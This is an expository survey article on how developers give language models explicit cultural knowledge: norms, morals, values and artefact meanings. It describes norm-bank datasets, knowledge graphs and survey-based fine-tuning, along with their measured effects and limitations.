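# Explicit cultural knowledge in language models: norms, morals, values and the meanings of artefacts

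## What cultural knowledge consists of and why models are given it explicitly

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. In the process it picks up a good deal about human cultures, such as when festivals fall, what people eat for breakfast and how to open a formal letter. This knowledge is implicit, because nobody selected it to teach the model about culture. Explicit cultural knowledge is what someone deliberately prepares for a model to use. It may be a list of written norms, a graph linking customs to countries, a set of labelled examples, or a small block of numbers that developers add to a model to shift its behaviour.

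The aim is culturally appropriate output, meaning text that suits the norms, values and shared meanings of its audience in their situation. In *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, Pawar, Park and colleagues (2024) say that a model has to recognise the social context of a request and then interpret the parts of the request in that context. Cultural context matters much more for some requests than for others. For example, it matters for identifying hate speech, because what counts as hate speech varies between cultures, but not for arithmetic.

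The word "explicit" has a second meaning in this literature. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call a prompt explicit when it states the user's culture, for instance with the words "I live in" and a country. Here "explicit" describes the request, which itself contains almost no cultural knowledge, so the model has to supply the rest from what it already holds.

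### The elements of culture

*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024), a survey of 127 papers in natural language processing (NLP), gives the most detailed inventory of what culture consists of. It draws on anthropology, where most definitions of culture involve people and how they interact, and divides culture into eleven elements in three branches.

| Branch | Element | Example |
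|---|---|---|
| Ideational | Concepts | Nowruz, the Persian new year |
| Ideational | Knowledge | Tofu pudding is usually sweet in southern China and salty in the north |
| Ideational | Values | Standards of beauty |
| Ideational | Norms and morals | Obedience to parents |
| Ideational | Artefacts | A poem |
| Linguistic | Dialects | African American English |
| Linguistic | Styles, registers and genres | Slang, or the folk tale |
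| Social | Relationship | Chinese has separate words for elder and younger siblings |
| Social | Context | Speaking at a wedding |
| Social | Communicative goals | Refusing, apologising, persuading |
| Social | Demographics | Household income |

A norm is a shared expectation about how people in a group should behave in a kind of situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts as norms rules against theft and rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. The encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they believe others follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is nearly universal but is not a social norm in this sense, because people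 don't do it on condition that others do. A dataset that records only what people usually do therefore does not record their norms.

A moral is a rule or judgement about right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense of "morality", the code that a society or group puts forward, from a normative sense, the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. Similarly, a single written moral can be descriptive, reporting what a group holds, or prescriptive, telling people what they ought to do. Liu and colleagues observe that NLP research often overlooks this difference. A model advising someone who is thinking of leaving a marriage should answer quite differently if it is given "most people in this town disapprove of divorce" than if it is given "divorce is wrong".

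Values are more abstract. A value is a belief about what is desirable, and people use their values to judge things. They also rank their values by importance, so two groups can share a value but differ over how much they would give up for it. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist who developed a widely used theory of basic values, distinguishes values, which apply across situations, from norms, which usually concern specific actions.

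An artefact is a product of human culture, such as a garment, a dish, a story or a ritual object. Its artefact meaning is what it stands for, evokes or does socially within a group, beyond the facts about what it is. The inventory above includes artefacts but has no separate category for their meaning. Pawar and colleagues list the meaning of artefacts, along with values and "pragmatically motivated features", among the things a model must understand to respond well. Pragmatic features are the aspects of language that depend on who speaks to whom and why, such as politeness, indirectness and honorifics (word forms that mark respect). They also have no single category in the inventory, since they draw on style, relationship and communicative goal.

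Other schemes divide the subject differently. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) identifies four places where language and culture meet: linguistic form and style; common ground, the knowledge people assume they share; aboutness, the topics people care to talk about; and objectives and values. The longer inventory has no category for aboutness, though cultures do differ in this way. Beer reviews, for example, are a standard test for software that detects opinions, but they mean little in a culture that does not drink beer. Liu and colleagues object that the four-part scheme covers too little of the social side of culture.

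In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) examined what researchers measure when they study culture, instead of defining it. They found no explicit definition in more than 90 papers. Researchers had defined culture implicitly through their choice of dataset, and Adilazuarda and colleagues call what each dataset captures a "proxy" for culture. Demographic proxies identify a group, most often by region or language, and semantic proxies identify a subject such as food, kinship terms or etiquette. In a study of festivals in Indonesia, the country is the demographic proxy and festivals are the semantic proxy.

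A newer scheme, in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025), sorts culture by depth, from visible symbols through rituals and behaviour to values. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies tests by whether they treat culture as knowledge, as preference, as bias, or as dynamics, meaning something people enact in a particular exchange. It argues that most of the prominent tests are limited to knowledge and preference.

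The eleven-part inventory is the most useful of these for building a resource, because it works as a checklist. The proxies are better for interpreting other people's results, because they prompt the reader to ask what a "cultural" score measured. Neither solves the problem that anthropologists describe as the gap between thin and thick description. "People of this group take off their shoes indoors" is a thin description. A thick description adds the setting and how the people explain the practice, which seldom fits in a one-line norm.

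### An everyday request

Suppose a junior engineer in Shanghai asks a model for help. A senior colleague has invited her to a housewarming dinner, she cannot go, and she wants a short message in Chinese and an idea for a small gift to send instead. (The case is an illustration, and real offices in Shanghai differ a good deal from one another.)

The message should protect the colleague's standing even if that makes it less frank, which reflects a value that ranks respect for seniority above directness. The expectation that she give a reason and offer to make up for her absence is a norm, a rule about what a person should do in this kind of situation. The gift involves artefact meaning. A wall clock is a practical present for a new home, but in Mandarin "to give a clock" sounds the same as a phrase for attending a dying relative, and many people take the gift as an ill omen. The model could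 not learn to avoid this gift from a description of clocks as objects. The wording depends on pragmatic features. She would use the colleague's surname and title, choose the respectful pronoun *nín* over the ordinary *nǐ*, and put the regret first so that she can refuse without a flat "no".

A model can get any one of these right and still fail on the others, for example by writing a suitably deferential note that recommends the clock. It also can't work out the wording from the value alone, because the same intention takes different forms in different places. Hershcovich and colleagues give the example of offering help, which a Polish speaker can politely do in the imperative, where English speakers would expect a question. The four kinds also overlap. Liu and colleagues point out that in Korea and Japan, the wrong level of politeness can itself violate a norm.

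### Why general training may fall short

Developers train language models in two broad phases. In pretraining, the models learn to predict text from web pages and other large collections. In post-training, developers train them further on smaller, chosen datasets so that they follow instructions, reason well and avoid harm. Cultural material is spread unevenly across both phases.

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a model to tag 5.6 million samples for cultural content. It found such content in about 65% of samples from a multilingual pretraining corpus, but in only 12% of an instruction-following dataset, 18% of a preference-training dataset and under 1% of a reasoning dataset. The exact figures are uncertain because the tagger read whole documents in the pretraining corpus but only the prompts in the other datasets, and human annotators agreed only modestly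 on what counts as cultural. These problems are unlikely to explain a drop from 65% to below 1%. Cultural content is also unevenly distributed by region. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), an audit of web text for pretraining, found some material for every combination of region and cultural topic it checked, but the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. Comparisons with opinion surveys also show a regional skew, with models' answers closest to those of Western populations.

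Scarcity is part of the problem, but models also fail to use the cultural knowledge they have. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models conversations with hints of the user's country. The models could name the country almost every time from one or two hints, but they often still answered in the wrong units of measurement. Instructing them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap in the bigger models.

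Longer writing shows the same pattern. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had people from across India mark up stories that models had written about their regions, and 88% of the stories misrepresented the culture in some way. The researchers then turned the errors into direct questions. Models answered 77% of these correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages, so they had much of the relevant knowledge but had not used it in the stories. Weak command of the local languages may explain part of the lower score in them. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covers roughly 80 models, attributes many poor local-language answers to this weakness, which hides cultural knowledge that the model has.

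Researchers disagree about how much cultural knowledge models lack and how much they have but fail to use. If a model already has the knowledge, explicit knowledge need only serve as a reminder. Sahu and colleagues reject the general assumption that models already have it. The evidence for unused knowledge comes largely from matters with a checkable answer, such as pumpkins and temperature scales. Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because countries standardise them, whereas they do not standardise norms. It would therefore be rash to infer that a model also has unused knowledge of the etiquette of a Shanghai housewarming.

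Another reason to doubt it is that people rarely write such expectations down. Norms can work without a written code, and children learn many of them without deliberate teaching. A corpus of text will tend to miss what its writers had no reason to state. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four frontier models with survey ratings of everyday behaviour from 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were better at telling societies apart on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. The researchers provisionally suggest that people may write more openly about differences over vulgar behaviour. Their data cannot show whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

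Some of this knowledge may be impossible to write down. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) takes up the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a social system and which people gain by taking part in it. Models clearly acquire some of this knowledge, since they could not follow ordinary language without it, but it is unclear whether they can acquire all of it by present methods. Explicit knowledge helps most with expectations that members of a group can state if asked but have had no reason to publish.

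### How models receive the knowledge

The simplest method is prompting, or putting instructions or information into the text the model reads before it answers. For example, a developer could add a line about clocks as gifts. With retrieval, a search system finds stored texts relevant to the request, perhaps from a norm bank (a structured collection of written norms), and adds them to the model's input.

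Other methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it can make the model worse at things it did well before. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) that developers add to a model and train while leaving the original parameters fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to people's choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without the reinforcement learning step.

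Researchers often use a model judge to check whether any of this worked. The judge is a language model that scores the final answer written by the responder model. A judge is cheap and fast, but if it learned from the same skewed text as the responder, it may not flag the clock as a mistake.

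## Collecting norms and practices as structured records

The builders of a norm bank first have to decide what each record will hold, because anything that doesn't fit the format is lost. Existing formats differ mainly in their basic unit, which may be a judgement, a situation, a conversation, a fact about a country or a claim that several people have made online.

### Rules of thumb and situations

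The simplest unit is the rule of thumb, a sentence that pairs an action with a judgement of it, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 292,000 of these in *Social Chemistry 101*. They showed crowd workers 104,000 one-sentence situations from the Dear Abby advice column, a corpus of everyday stories, and two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask strangers to judge their behaviour. For each situation, the workers wrote between one and five rules, as if explaining good conduct to a five-year-old. They wrote four about punching a friend who stole from you: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. The dataset keeps all the rules for a situation, even when they conflict.

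Workers then labelled each rule with twelve attributes. Some connect the rule to the situation, for example by marking which character should follow it. Others describe the social expectation: how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal, how much cultural pressure people feel about it, and how many people would probably agree with the rule. Judgement and pressure were worth recording separately, because workers rated some actions as morally neutral but subject to strong pressure, and others as morally good or bad but up to the individual.

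The record has no field for the group that holds the norm. Forbes and colleagues confined the study to English-speaking cultures in North America, so a developer who uses the rules elsewhere applies North American norms that are worded as if they were universal. The public data also leaves out details about the workers. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses 400 rules, each labelled by 50 people, and its researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the labellers' age, gender and income. The records also tend to leave out exceptions, because the instructions discouraged rules as specific as one about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother.

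*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) captures exceptions by tying each norm to a setting, such as a restaurant, and to conditions on the environment (time of day, noise, the country), each person's role, attributes such as age or religion, and whatever else the person is doing. Each record labels the behaviour "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". Spitting at a dentist's office, for instance, is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is checking in. Conditions can also combine in ways that nobody could predict from each one alone. It is typically fine for a waiter to drink soda, and fine to drink soda while working, but a waiter should not drink soda while working.

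To get these contrasts, the researchers reversed the usual order of work, starting from a behaviour that GPT-3 had suggested and asking annotators for situations in which it would earn each label. This produced 155,000 norms in 129 settings, with an average of 2.6 conditions each. The annotators, all in the United States, took a qualifying test, received personal feedback and earned a median of $30 an hour. Even so, outside raters judged only about half of the finished records fully correct.

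Ziems and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to differences in what people know. One annotator recorded that honouring one's ancestors is normal at Cambodian New Year, and another, who probably didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. The raters judged 61% of the situations from one version of GPT-3 correct, against 55% of the human ones, and the researchers suspect that GPT-3 produced more typical situations. Unusual norms can therefore get lower correctness scores, and these are the norms a model is least likely to know already.

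The labels also do not separate social norms from habits, because "expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do. Even so, fine-tuning on the records raised a small model's accuracy at choosing between two actions on moral grounds from 64.3% to 71.1%.

### Norms found in conversation

*NormSAGE* (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022) collects norms from dialogue, because people follow and break norms whenever they talk. Each record holds a norm in one English sentence, the dialogue that prompted it, verdicts on whether the norm is correct and whether the speakers follow or break it, and an explanation of each verdict. In a scene from the British sitcom *Citizen Khan*, for example, Mr Khan talks over the property manager. The norm is that people should listen to others and give them a chance to speak, and the verdict is "contradict" because Mr Khan does neither.

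This method, called NormSage, uses GPT-3 for nearly every step. GPT-3 first generates norms from five lines of dialogue. The researchers then ask it whether each norm is correct and discard the norm if the probability of "yes", relative to "no", is below 0.7. Next they ask whether the dialogue entails the norm, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it, and discard norms with a relevance score under 0.6. Human raters chose norms from the full method as the best for a dialogue in about 70% of cases. They chose rules retrieved from Social Chemistry 101 in about 6%, largely because rules written for Reddit posts rarely fit a new conversation.

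A model that checks its own output may accept too many errors. On 100 norms that people had judged, a model one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3 separated correct norms from incorrect ones better than GPT-3 did. The researchers think GPT-3 may have been biased towards the norms because it had generated them.

Only 1,250 of the roughly 20,500 norms are specific to a culture, and those come largely from television scripts, such as *Citizen Khan* for norms about Pakistani weddings. When the names were hidden, people who knew both cultures in a pair matched norms to the right culture 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is limited evidence that the norms are accurate, since stereotypes are also easy to recognise. The method also records every norm in English, even when the speakers are Chinese, so it loses the wording that conveyed politeness.

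### Facts from the web and from models

Other collections record facts about a group instead of judgements. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) presents CANDLE, in which each record consists of a subject (a country or region, religion or occupation), a facet such as food or clothing, and a sentence. One record for China and clothing is that the bride usually wears red at a traditional wedding.

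The researchers filtered these sentences from a large web crawl. To cover food in 196 countries, they started with 8 billion sentences, of which 300 million mentioned a country. About 13 million of those made general claims rather than describing particular events, and 769,000 were about food. The researchers grouped similar sentences, had GPT-3 summarise each group in one sentence, and kept 8,800 groups. The whole collection has 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 groups.

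CANDLE ranks its groups partly by frequency and partly by distinctiveness, meaning how rarely the same claim appears for other subjects. This removes platitudes. When the researchers asked GPT-3 directly about clothing in China, for example, it answered that people wear coats and scarves in winter. But ranking by distinctiveness also favours striking claims over the ordinary ones that describe most of daily life.

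*Massively Multi-Cultural Knowledge Acquisition & LM Benchmarking* (2024) introduces CultureAtlas, which takes its sentences from Wikipedia pages on cultural subjects. A classifier keeps general assertions, about 52% of the sentences, and drops sentences about particular events, such as one year's university rankings. Each remaining sentence gets a profile based on set questions, including whether it concerns a social norm, a belief or ritual, history or politics. Some records apply to a region within a country. According to *CALM* (2026), CultureAtlas also sorts groups by the amount of data about them and by their economic development, with Laos, Bhutan and Serbia among the "low-resource" groups. Developers can therefore test a model separately on the groups with the least text.

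In *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) collected statements by prompting GPT-3.5 instead of using the web. Each record in their collection, MANGO, has a concept, a culture and a statement, for example "tipping", "Japan" and "not a common practice". They prompted the model with either a concept, such as chopsticks, or a culture, such as Japan, then used the new concepts and cultures from its answers as prompts for a second run. After filtering and grouping, they had 167,000 statements.

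Grouping assertions changes the content of the records. In a worked example, the researchers merge nine assertions about tipping in Japan, only four of which mention rudeness, into one sentence stating that tipping is uncommon and can seem rude. The merged record has a frequency of nine, which appears to support both parts of the sentence. A filter also rejects any assertion whose cultural group includes words like "some", "many" or "parts of". It is meant to remove vague labels such as "some parts of Asia", but it would also remove a careful statement about some people in Japan.

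### Descriptors from people's own accounts

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *CultureBank* that formal sources such as Wikipedia miss everyday practice, and that existing collections state customs as if everyone in a group behaved alike, so they drew on social media. Their record, a "cultural descriptor", has eleven fields: the group, the context, the actor, the recipient, their relation, the actor's behaviour, the recipient's behaviour, the goal, the topic, any other description, and the level of agreement. One descriptor states that Norwegians, particularly in the north, eat sweets only on Saturdays, with an agreement of 0.8. The group need not be a country, and examples include "Californian" and "international student".

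The researchers began with 720,000 English comments on TikTok posts tagged "culturaldifference" or "cultureshock". One language model extracted the fields from each relevant comment. An algorithm grouped similar extracts, and the researchers dropped groups with fewer than five extracts. Another model summarised each remaining group. The agreement level is the share of comments in a group that endorse the behaviour. After the researchers filtered out offensive content, about 12,000 descriptors remained from TikTok. The same method yielded about 11,000 from Reddit.

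The agreement field is the best feature of this design. A descriptor about Australians not tipping has an agreement of 0.5, which indicates that a model shouldn't treat it as a rule. But a developer who leaves out the number can badly misread a record. For example, one descriptor describes South Africans as frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes, with an agreement of only 0.1. The records also show dissent only as a number, because the summarising model was instructed to include only the dominant opinion where comments conflicted.

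The source also skews the collection towards whatever startles visitors, since people tend to post about culture shock when something has surprised them. No field records whether someone describing Norway is a Norwegian or a tourist, and Shi and colleagues recommend that future datasets record this. The five-comment minimum removes noise, but it probably also removes practices of small communities that few people discuss in English.

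To test whether the records help, the researchers fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B in two stages, first on the records and then on questions and answers about descriptors it had handled badly. They scored models by asking GPT-4 whether each answer contained the relevant cultural knowledge. Mixtral's score rose from 66.9 to 67.5, or to 68.7 when the second stage used DPO. Two human judges found the DPO version more culturally aware than the original in 36% of comparisons and equally good in 49%.

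The results were less consistent on CultureNLI, a test in which American and Indian annotators labelled whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score slightly, from 59.9 to 61.5 on the American labels and from 60.8 to 61.3 on the Indian ones. The DPO version, which did best on the researchers' own test, fell to 56.3 and 55.4.

### What the numbers in a record count

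Most of these collections give each record a number, which readers can easily mistake for the share of a group that holds the norm.

| Collection | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Anticipated agreement | A worker's guess at how many people would agree |
| NormSage | Correctness | The probability that GPT-3 calls the norm correct |
| CANDLE | Frequency | Web sentences that make a similar claim |
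| MANGO | Frequency | Times GPT-3.5 produced a similar assertion |
| CultureBank | Agreement | The share of grouped comments that endorse the behaviour |

CultureBank comes closest to measuring the share because its number is based on what several people wrote, but those people chose to comment on a post about culture shock. Only a survey of the group can measure the share directly.

### Linking records into chains

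Many customs are sequences, like the steps from proposal to marriage in Indonesia, and a collection of separate facts loses their order. Tonga, Liu and colleagues built the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph to preserve that order (*LLMs as Cultural Archives*, January 2026). Its basic record is a triple of two actions and the relation between them, which reads as "if this, then that". The graph uses five relations, in which x is the person who acts and o is anyone else.

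| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xNeed | What x must do first | Cook a meal → gather ingredients |
| xEffect | What happens to x | Give a gift → get thanks |
| xNext | What x will want to do next | Buy groceries → cook |
| oEffect | What happens to others | Insult someone → they feel angry |
| oNext | What others will want to do next | Call the police → send officers |

The researchers took xNeed, xEffect and oEffect from ATOMIC, an older graph of everyday cause and effect that pays little attention to culture, and added the other two. They built the graph for China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan as follows:

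1. They gave GPT-4o 65 subtopics, from breakfast to inheritance, and asked for as many if-then statements as possible about each country. They did this in English and again in the country's own language.
2. They took the xNext and oNext triples and asked GPT-4o to fill in the steps between the two actions.
3. They asked it to carry on from the second action to whatever might follow.
4. They compared each newly reached action with the actions already in the graph. If the closest match had a similarity above 0.8, they used the existing action, and otherwise they added the new one.
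5. They kept at most six continuations of each action and repeated the expansion, for three rounds in all.

The merging in step 4 turns separate sequences into a graph. Without it, "offer guests tea" and "serve tea to guests" would begin two unconnected chains. But merging by a general measure of similarity may also combine two actions whose small difference matters locally, such as two ways of greeting an elder.

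After removing duplicates, the researchers had 37,363 triples in English and 16,709 in the other languages. Two native speakers from each country then rated samples. The table gives the percentage of the time they answered "yes" when asked whether a triple was culturally relevant, whether it was correct, and whether a whole chain was coherent.

| Country | Language | Relevant | Correct | Coherent |
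|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | English | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| China | English | 80.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 |
| China | Chinese | 59.1 | 85.2 | 59.9 |
| Egypt | English | 56.9 | 89.2 | 96.1 |
| Egypt | Arabic | 13.4 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Japan | English | 72.7 | 88.3 | 42.9 |
| Japan | Japanese | 55.9 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia | English | 40.0 | 81.0 | 72.2 |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 42.1 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

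Raters judged 82.8% of the Arabic triples that GPT-4o wrote about Egypt to be correct, but only 13.4% to be relevant, meaning specific to the country rather than true almost anywhere. Most of the triples were therefore true but not specific to Egypt.

English chains scored higher on correctness than local-language chains for all four countries that had both versions. On other measures, the local-language chains sometimes scored higher, by a small margin for Indonesia and a large one for the coherence of chains about Japan. The English chains about Japan were more than four times as long as the Japanese ones, which gave them more chances to go wrong. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the English chains about Egypt were nearly as long and raters found 96% of them coherent.

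Tonga and colleagues attribute the English advantage to a shortage of training text in the other languages. That would fit with *The Masked Advantage*, which found that weak command of a local language hides cultural knowledge. The ratings can't distinguish this explanation from another possibility, which is that English text about Egypt often addresses foreigners and so dwells on what is distinctive, while Egyptians writing in Arabic have no need to explain it.

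### What the graph does for smaller models

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o's knowledge could help twelve smaller models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters). They retrieved either five relevant triples or one chain and added them to the prompt. The tests were IndoCulture, which covers eleven Indonesian provinces, and ArabCulture, which covers thirteen Arab countries. Both offer three answers to each question. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with questions in English and in Indonesian or Arabic ("local").

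| Method | IndoCulture, English | ArabCulture, English | IndoCulture, local | ArabCulture, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | −3.8 | −4.6 | −3.0 | −2.1 |
| MANGO | +0.6 | −1.3 | +1.0 | −1.7 |
| English triples | +0.8 | −0.7 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| English chains | +0.7 | −1.5 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Local-language triples | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Local-language chains | +1.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −1.5 |

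No method gained more than 1.2 points on average. When the questions were in English, local-language records helped most, and local-language triples were the only addition that raised the ArabCulture average. This is a little surprising, since raters had mostly preferred the English records. This advantage of local-language records disappeared when the questions were in the local language, where English triples did best on IndoCulture and every addition lowered the ArabCulture average.

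Individual models differed widely from these averages. With English questions and Arabic triples, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.3% to 59.6% on ArabCulture, while the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.3% to 37.2%. Several models stayed near 34%, roughly chance, whatever the prompt contained. Limited coverage may be part of the problem, because Egypt is the only Arab country in the graph. The larger instruction-tuned models showed smaller or mixed gains, so the averages are a poor guide to how much today's leading models would improve.

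Asking the models to reason step by step made them perform worse. The researchers conclude that cultural common sense depends more on intuition than on explicit logic. That conclusion may be too general, since it is based on small models, and Miao and colleagues found that larger ones improved when they first inferred the user's background.

When models completed the sentence themselves, local-language records again helped most. With English prompts, one measure of similarity to the reference answer rose by just over three points on both tests, but a second measure barely changed.

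The graph was more useful for writing stories. Three instruction-tuned models wrote five-sentence stories set in China, Indonesia and Egypt, with and without a chain from the graph, and two people rated each story from 1 to 10. In English, the chains raised cultural relevance for every model and country. Llama's scores rose by 1.4 points on average, and from 6.3 to 8.7 for stories about Egypt. MANGO's separate facts helped less and sometimes not at all, which suggests that recording the order of events is useful, at least for a task that needs a plot.

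Results were less consistent when the models wrote in the local language. Llama's Indonesian stories rose from 4.7 to 6.3 for cultural relevance, but its Arabic stories did not improve, and Qwen's got slightly worse. Raters gave the fluency of Llama's Arabic stories about 2 out of 10 even without the graph, and a model that writes Arabic this poorly can make little use of better information about Egyptian customs.

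### Asking models or asking people

Extraction from models is quick. NormSage takes about nine seconds per dialogue, which its creators say is more than ten times as fast as human annotation. MANGO covers some 11,000 cultural groups, compared with CANDLE's 386 subjects. But a model can return only what it absorbed in training, in roughly the same proportions. For example, MANGO has 9,097 assertions about the United States and 73 about Maori culture.

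Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimate the differences between societies. A collection of records drawn from a model may well understate these differences too, even if raters find nothing wrong with any single record.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's own assertions help it little. Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 500 quiz questions about culture. It answered 77.0% correctly without added assertions, 75.4% with related assertions it had written itself, and 81.4% with assertions from CANDLE. The sentences from the web evidently supplied something that GPT-3 had not produced on request. MANGO is a partial counterexample, because human judges preferred dialogue responses that drew on its assertions, even though the models already had cultural knowledge.

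Stereotypes are a risk with either source. Native speakers checked samples of 30 triples about weddings and death from the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph. They flagged none of the triples about China as stereotyped or overgeneralised, but flagged 20% of the Japanese-language triples about Japan. People's own posts can be considerably worse. Other researchers had mined the StereoKG collection from Twitter and Reddit with little filtering, and in the CANDLE study 18% of its assertions were judged offensive by at least one rater. The figure was 1% for both CANDLE and GPT-3, though GPT-3's assertions were blander.

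Collecting norms from people takes more work at every stage than extracting them from a model. Before the main annotation for NormBank began, each of 2,502 practice submissions received between 75 and 200 words of written feedback. Extraction avoids this effort only if nobody checks the output. Ten native speakers spent about three hours each checking the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph and covered roughly 5% of its triples. Each had lived in the relevant country for at least ten years and had two parents from there. A community-based collection would rely on the same kind of people from the start, and they may want a say in who owns the records.

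## Deriving values and moral judgements from surveys

Surveys put the same question to a sample chosen to represent a group, so they can show how many of its members hold a view, which the counts in most norm collections cannot. But they yield only short answers to general questions, and researchers still have to turn those answers into something a model can read or learn from.

### What the surveys record

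Most researchers in this area use the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981 and has since covered more than 120 societies. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 cases from 66 countries and territories for the seventh wave. According to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*, the organisers closed that wave in April 2024 with late data from India, collected in 2023. Anyone training a model on this wave now is using responses at least three years old.

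One WVS question asks how important family is in the respondent's life, with four options from "very important" to "not at all important". Others ask whether things such as divorce or abortion are justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The first kind measures a value, and the second gives a descriptive moral. Neither describes a situation, so the WVS is little help to the engineer in Shanghai who wants to decline a dinner politely.

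The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede defined culture as the "collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes one group from another. For national culture, BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* explains, the group is the nation. Each country gets a score from 0 to 100 on six dimensions, which EBSCO's *Hofstede's cultural dimensions theory* lists as power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. UNC's *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research* says he gathered the original data at IBM between 1967 and 1973, from more than 100,000 people in 50 countries and three regions. Studying one company made the countries easier to compare, but IBM's staff were hardly typical of their populations. The scores also describe nations, so they are a poor guide to what any one person values.

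Schwartz began with individuals. In the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), he objects that surveys usually measure values through attitudes in separate areas such as religion, politics and work, which gives a piecemeal picture. His theory has ten basic values, including security, tradition and self-direction, arranged in a circle where neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite ones conflict. Schwartz (2012) later divided the ten into nineteen.

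Schwartz's method measures values indirectly. In the European Social Survey version, as GESIS describes it, respondents hear 21 short portraits of people, such as one who likes to think up new ideas and be creative, and say how much each person is like them. Schwartz found that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, but that most societies rank values in a similar order on average. A national average can therefore hide much of the variation that a model would need to represent.

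### From answers to training data

The early experiments used models that are now obsolete, but their methods are still in use. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, turned each respondent's answer into a sentence of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]" and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the results. They tested the model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to opposite endings of a sentence, such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable" after "In [country] getting a divorce is". They then correlated these scores with each country's average rating in the WVS, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

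| Kept out of training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of country and topic | 0.271 | 0.832 |
| Whole countries | 0.225 | 0.759 |
| Whole topics | 0.286 | 0.508 |

These correlations pool differences between topics with differences between countries. A model that had learned only that people everywhere condemn violence more than divorce would do fairly well on a country it had never seen. That knowledge would help much less with a new topic, which probably explains why the improvement there was smaller. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's correlation with a separate set of moral ratings by English speakers, from 0.80 to 0.71.

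The best argument for using surveys is that answers from the people concerned can correct a model's errors about their moral views. Ramezani and Xu found such errors in GPT-3 without fine-tuning. It rated political violence and wife-beating in countries outside the rich West as more acceptable than survey respondents did, and homosexuality and divorce in rich Western countries as less acceptable than respondents did. A norm bank extracted from the same model would probably repeat these errors.

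Fine-tuning usually needs many examples, but a survey has few questions. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) expanded 50 WVS questions on seven topics into a training set by rewording the questions and keeping the answers fixed. GPT-4 rewrote each question with different sentence structures, and a filter discarded versions whose meaning seemed too far from the original, leaving five versions of each question. GPT-4 then made two questions from each version by replacing some words with synonyms, which added 500 questions to the original 50.

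The filter let through some faulty rewordings. One question asks whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life, but a reworded version replaces making them proud with bringing "vanity" to them. From that version, the model would learn a country's answer about pride as its answer about vanity. Such errors may be uncommon, since 50 people who had studied English rated the similarity of sampled pairs at 4.6 out of 5 on average.

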